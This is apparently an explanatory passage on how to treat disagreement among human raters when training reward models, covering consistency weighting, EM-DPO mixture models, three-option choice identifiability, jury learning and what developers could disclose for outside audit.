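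The assumption that each item has one true label fits judgements of offensive language less well. In the dataset Gordon and colleagues used, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. Gordon and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the evaluation took account of labels that differed from the majority's.

For general chatbot answers, the evidence favours the critics. Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved unclear prompts or personal preferences, and a reliability model would treat those disagreements as rater error.

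Pooling votes also hides how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer brief answers, by a margin of 1, and 30% strongly prefer detailed ones, by a margin of 3. Brief answers win 53% of the votes, but the average margin is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours detailed answers. The votes would look the same if everyone preferred brief answers by a margin of 0.1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, although that average is the best target for one model that serves several types of user. (The argument equates strong preferences with consistent choices. Someone can also choose consistently while caring little about the result.)

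### Telling error from difference

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices reveal little about why people disagree. A 50:50 split can mean that everyone is guessing, that half the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B, or that everyone sees a tie and has to pick something. These cases call for different responses, but they produce identical data, so no analysis of the votes can distinguish them.

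Two changes to data collection would separate these causes of disagreement. If raters can decline to choose, the team can count the ties directly. If some raters see the same pair twice, the team can compare the rate at which two raters disagree to the rate at which one rater gives different answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two rates is exactly half the variance between raters' stable preferences.

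In the 70/30 example, two raters drawn at random from a large pool disagree 45% of the time, while a rater who judges the same pair twice changes their answer 18% of the time. The gap of 27 percentage points comes from lasting differences in taste. If every rater instead chose at random, with a 66% chance of picking the brief answer, both rates would be 45%.

Measuring the gap for each pair separately takes a lot of data. The simulated tests used 512 single labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 judgements in which raters could decline to choose. A team could more easily measure the average gap over many similar pairs. Two hundred pairs judged by two people and another 200 judged twice by one person would give a standard error of about 4 points in the example. The method also assumes that the two judgements are independent, so a rater who remembers their first answer will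 make differences in taste look larger than they are.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who studied inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, propose scoring raters on their own consistency instead of their agreement with others. They suggest four checks:

- Time: does the rater give the same answer to the same item on another occasion?
- Framing: does the answer stay the same when only the wording changes?
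- Order: does it stay the same when the two outputs swap places?
- Related items: do answers to questions about the same value fit together?

A team could average the four results or take the lowest, then multiply each rater's contribution to the reward model's loss by the resulting score. In the 70/30 example, both groups repeat their choices 82% of the time, so minority raters would count as much as majority raters. The score needs to be adjusted for chance, because someone who clicks at random on two-way choices repeats half their answers. A weight equal to the raw repeat rate would give such a spammer 61% of a careful rater's influence.

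Nobody has yet shown that these weights improve a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether they do is an open empirical question. Their main tests covered repetition and wording, but not order. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

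Removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. But a filter for consistency may also favour strict raters, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. These results therefore do not show that the consistent raters were right.

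A consistent rater can still be wrong. For example, a rater who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president will choose that answer every time. The table compares four raters on three checks, assuming that an answer's length is unrelated to whether it is right on the gold questions.

| Rater | Agrees with Dawid-Skene's label on style pairs | Repeats their own choice | Right on gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
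| Careful, prefers brief answers | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Careful, prefers detailed answers | 10% | 82% | 90% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the shorter answer without reading | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The rater who reads nothing does best on the first two checks, so a team needs gold questions to catch that rater. It also needs either gold questions or repeated pairs to confirm that the careful minority is not guessing.

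Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding raters who understand the instructions differently by interviewing raters about how they interpret a criterion, or by testing whether groups of raters respond differently to particular items.

### Models with several types of rater

A mixture model assumes several types of rater and estimates the preferences of each type. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) combines this idea with DPO. Its method, EM-DPO, trains one copy of the language model for each type. Like Dawid-Skene, EM-DPO uses expectation-maximization, but it infers each rater's type rather than the right answer to each pair.

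The E-step estimates the probability that a rater belongs to each type. It multiplies the type's share of all raters by the probabilities that the type's model gives to the rater's choices, then scales the results to add up to 1. In the 70/30 example, a rater has a 79% chance of belonging to the minority after picking one detailed answer and a 99.7% chance after picking three. The M-step updates the shares and trains every copy on all the data, weighting each rater's choices by the probability that the rater belongs to that copy's type.

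If the developer can release only one model, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the copies to minimize the greatest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much worse the released model serves it than its own copy would. They tested this on simulated users from four countries, whose answers followed national opinion polls. The greatest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO, though both were measured against EM-DPO's own copies. The best copy for each country predicted choices more accurately than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan, but slightly less accurately for Indonesia and Mexico.

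Fitting a mixture can also make a bad habit look like a real preference. If enough raters always pick the shorter answer without reading, they become a type, and the rule about regret protects their interests too. Choices alone cannot show whether a type that reverses everyone else's preferences is made up of saboteurs or of people with different needs.

### Why three options reveal more than two

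EM-DPO can infer a rater's type from several of their choices, but many datasets contain only one choice per rater or do not record who made each choice. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that with such data, even unlimited pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify the mix of types.

In a simple example, three answers have lengths of −1, 0 and 1, and a rater's score for each is t times its length. In one population, everyone is indifferent to length (t = 0). In another, half the raters like long answers (t = 2) and half like short ones (t = −2). The table shows each population's choices under the Bradley-Terry formula and its extension to three options, both of which make the chance of picking an answer proportional to e^score.

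| Population | Longer answer wins any pair | Short is best of three | Medium is best of three | Long is best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half like long, half like short | 50% | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The populations give identical pairwise results but different best picks from three, because hardly anyone in the divided population puts the medium answer first.

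Chidambaram and colleagues take their general result from a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues. The result is that, given unlimited raters, one best pick per rater from three or more options determines the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of the answers' features, that these features vary freely, and that the answers a rater sees do not depend on the rater's taste. It also rules out distributions with too many extreme tastes. Many varied pairwise choices from each rater would work too, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a language model's representation of an answer often has thousands.

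In the example, the maxdiff model predicts that the divided population would pick one of the long and short answers as best and the other as worst 78% of the time, compared with 33% for the indifferent population. A best-worst choice from three answers includes the best pick that the theorem requires, but the theorem does not strictly cover this model, because its best pick follows a slightly different formula. If raters pick the best answer first, as though that were the only question, a team can apply the theorem to those picks alone.

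The features are essential because the problem becomes harder if every answer has its own separate score for each type. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that even complete rankings of three items cannot always determine the preferences of two types. (The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of best picks from the items that remain.) A best-worst choice from three gives a complete ranking, so it would face the same limit. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that rankings of four items are enough for two types, as is a combination of best picks from sets of two, three and four. A best-worst choice from four would need the extra question about the two middle items to give a complete ranking.

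The practical gain from a third option looks modest so far. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user.

| Training | Accuracy, first opposite | Accuracy, second opposite | Accuracy, third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
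| Separate DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Giving raters three options helped with the opposites, but the results stayed far below those with known types. The comparison also favours three options because a best pick from three settles two pairs, while a pairwise choice settles only one.

### Choosing a jury

In jury learning, the developer explicitly chooses whose judgement counts. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment for toxicity. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The program draws many matching juries from the raters in the dataset, predicts every juror's score and averages the scores within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages.

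The training data had 107,620 comments, each scored from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. On new comments, the model's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everyone. For Black raters, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that knew raters' demographic groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modeling differences between people in the same group.

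Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries, and analysed the juries designed by 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found in the training data, and they changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the make-up of a jury affects the classifications, but not that the new ones were better.

Under majority voting, a jury can still outvote its minority. In the 70/30 example, a jury with four seats for people who like detailed answers would choose the brief one, as the full pool does. Jury learning also has no separate measure of reliability. It predicts what each rater would say, even if the rater is careless, so a team would still need to remove spammers first. The dataset must record every characteristic the developer wants to use and contain enough raters with each one.

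### Who decides, and what outsiders could check

Every method gives somebody the power to settle disagreements, even when it looks like a neutral calculation.

| Method | Who or what decides | What the developer would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The largest group among the raters, and whoever recruited them | Who the raters were, and the votes on each pair |
| Dawid-Skene or Boltzmann model | Usually the largest group, with dissenting votes reduced or reversed | Votes with rater codes, estimated reliabilities, priors and starting values |
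| RE-PO | The raters and the language model in training | The same, plus the starting model |
| Consistency weights | Raters with stable answers, and whoever chose the checks | Repeated judgements, cutoffs, and how removing raters changed the labels |
| Mixture of types | The developer, who sets the number of types and how to combine them | The size of each type, and how well the final model serves it |
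| Jury learning | The developer, who chooses the jury | The jury's make-up, and the results with other juries |

If a developer published votes with a random code for each rater, outsiders could refit a reliability model and count the raters whose votes it reversed because their estimated accuracy was below one half. If 30% of a screened workforce fell in this group, a shared taste or a different reading of the instructions would be a more likely explanation than mass sabotage. The developer could then check what those raters had in common before discounting them.

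Checking a jury requires more sensitive data, because a rater's race, age and politics together could identify them. A developer could keep those records private and let outside auditors submit examples and change the jury. Gordon and colleagues' program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict, which would show auditors how much the verdict depended on who was on the jury.
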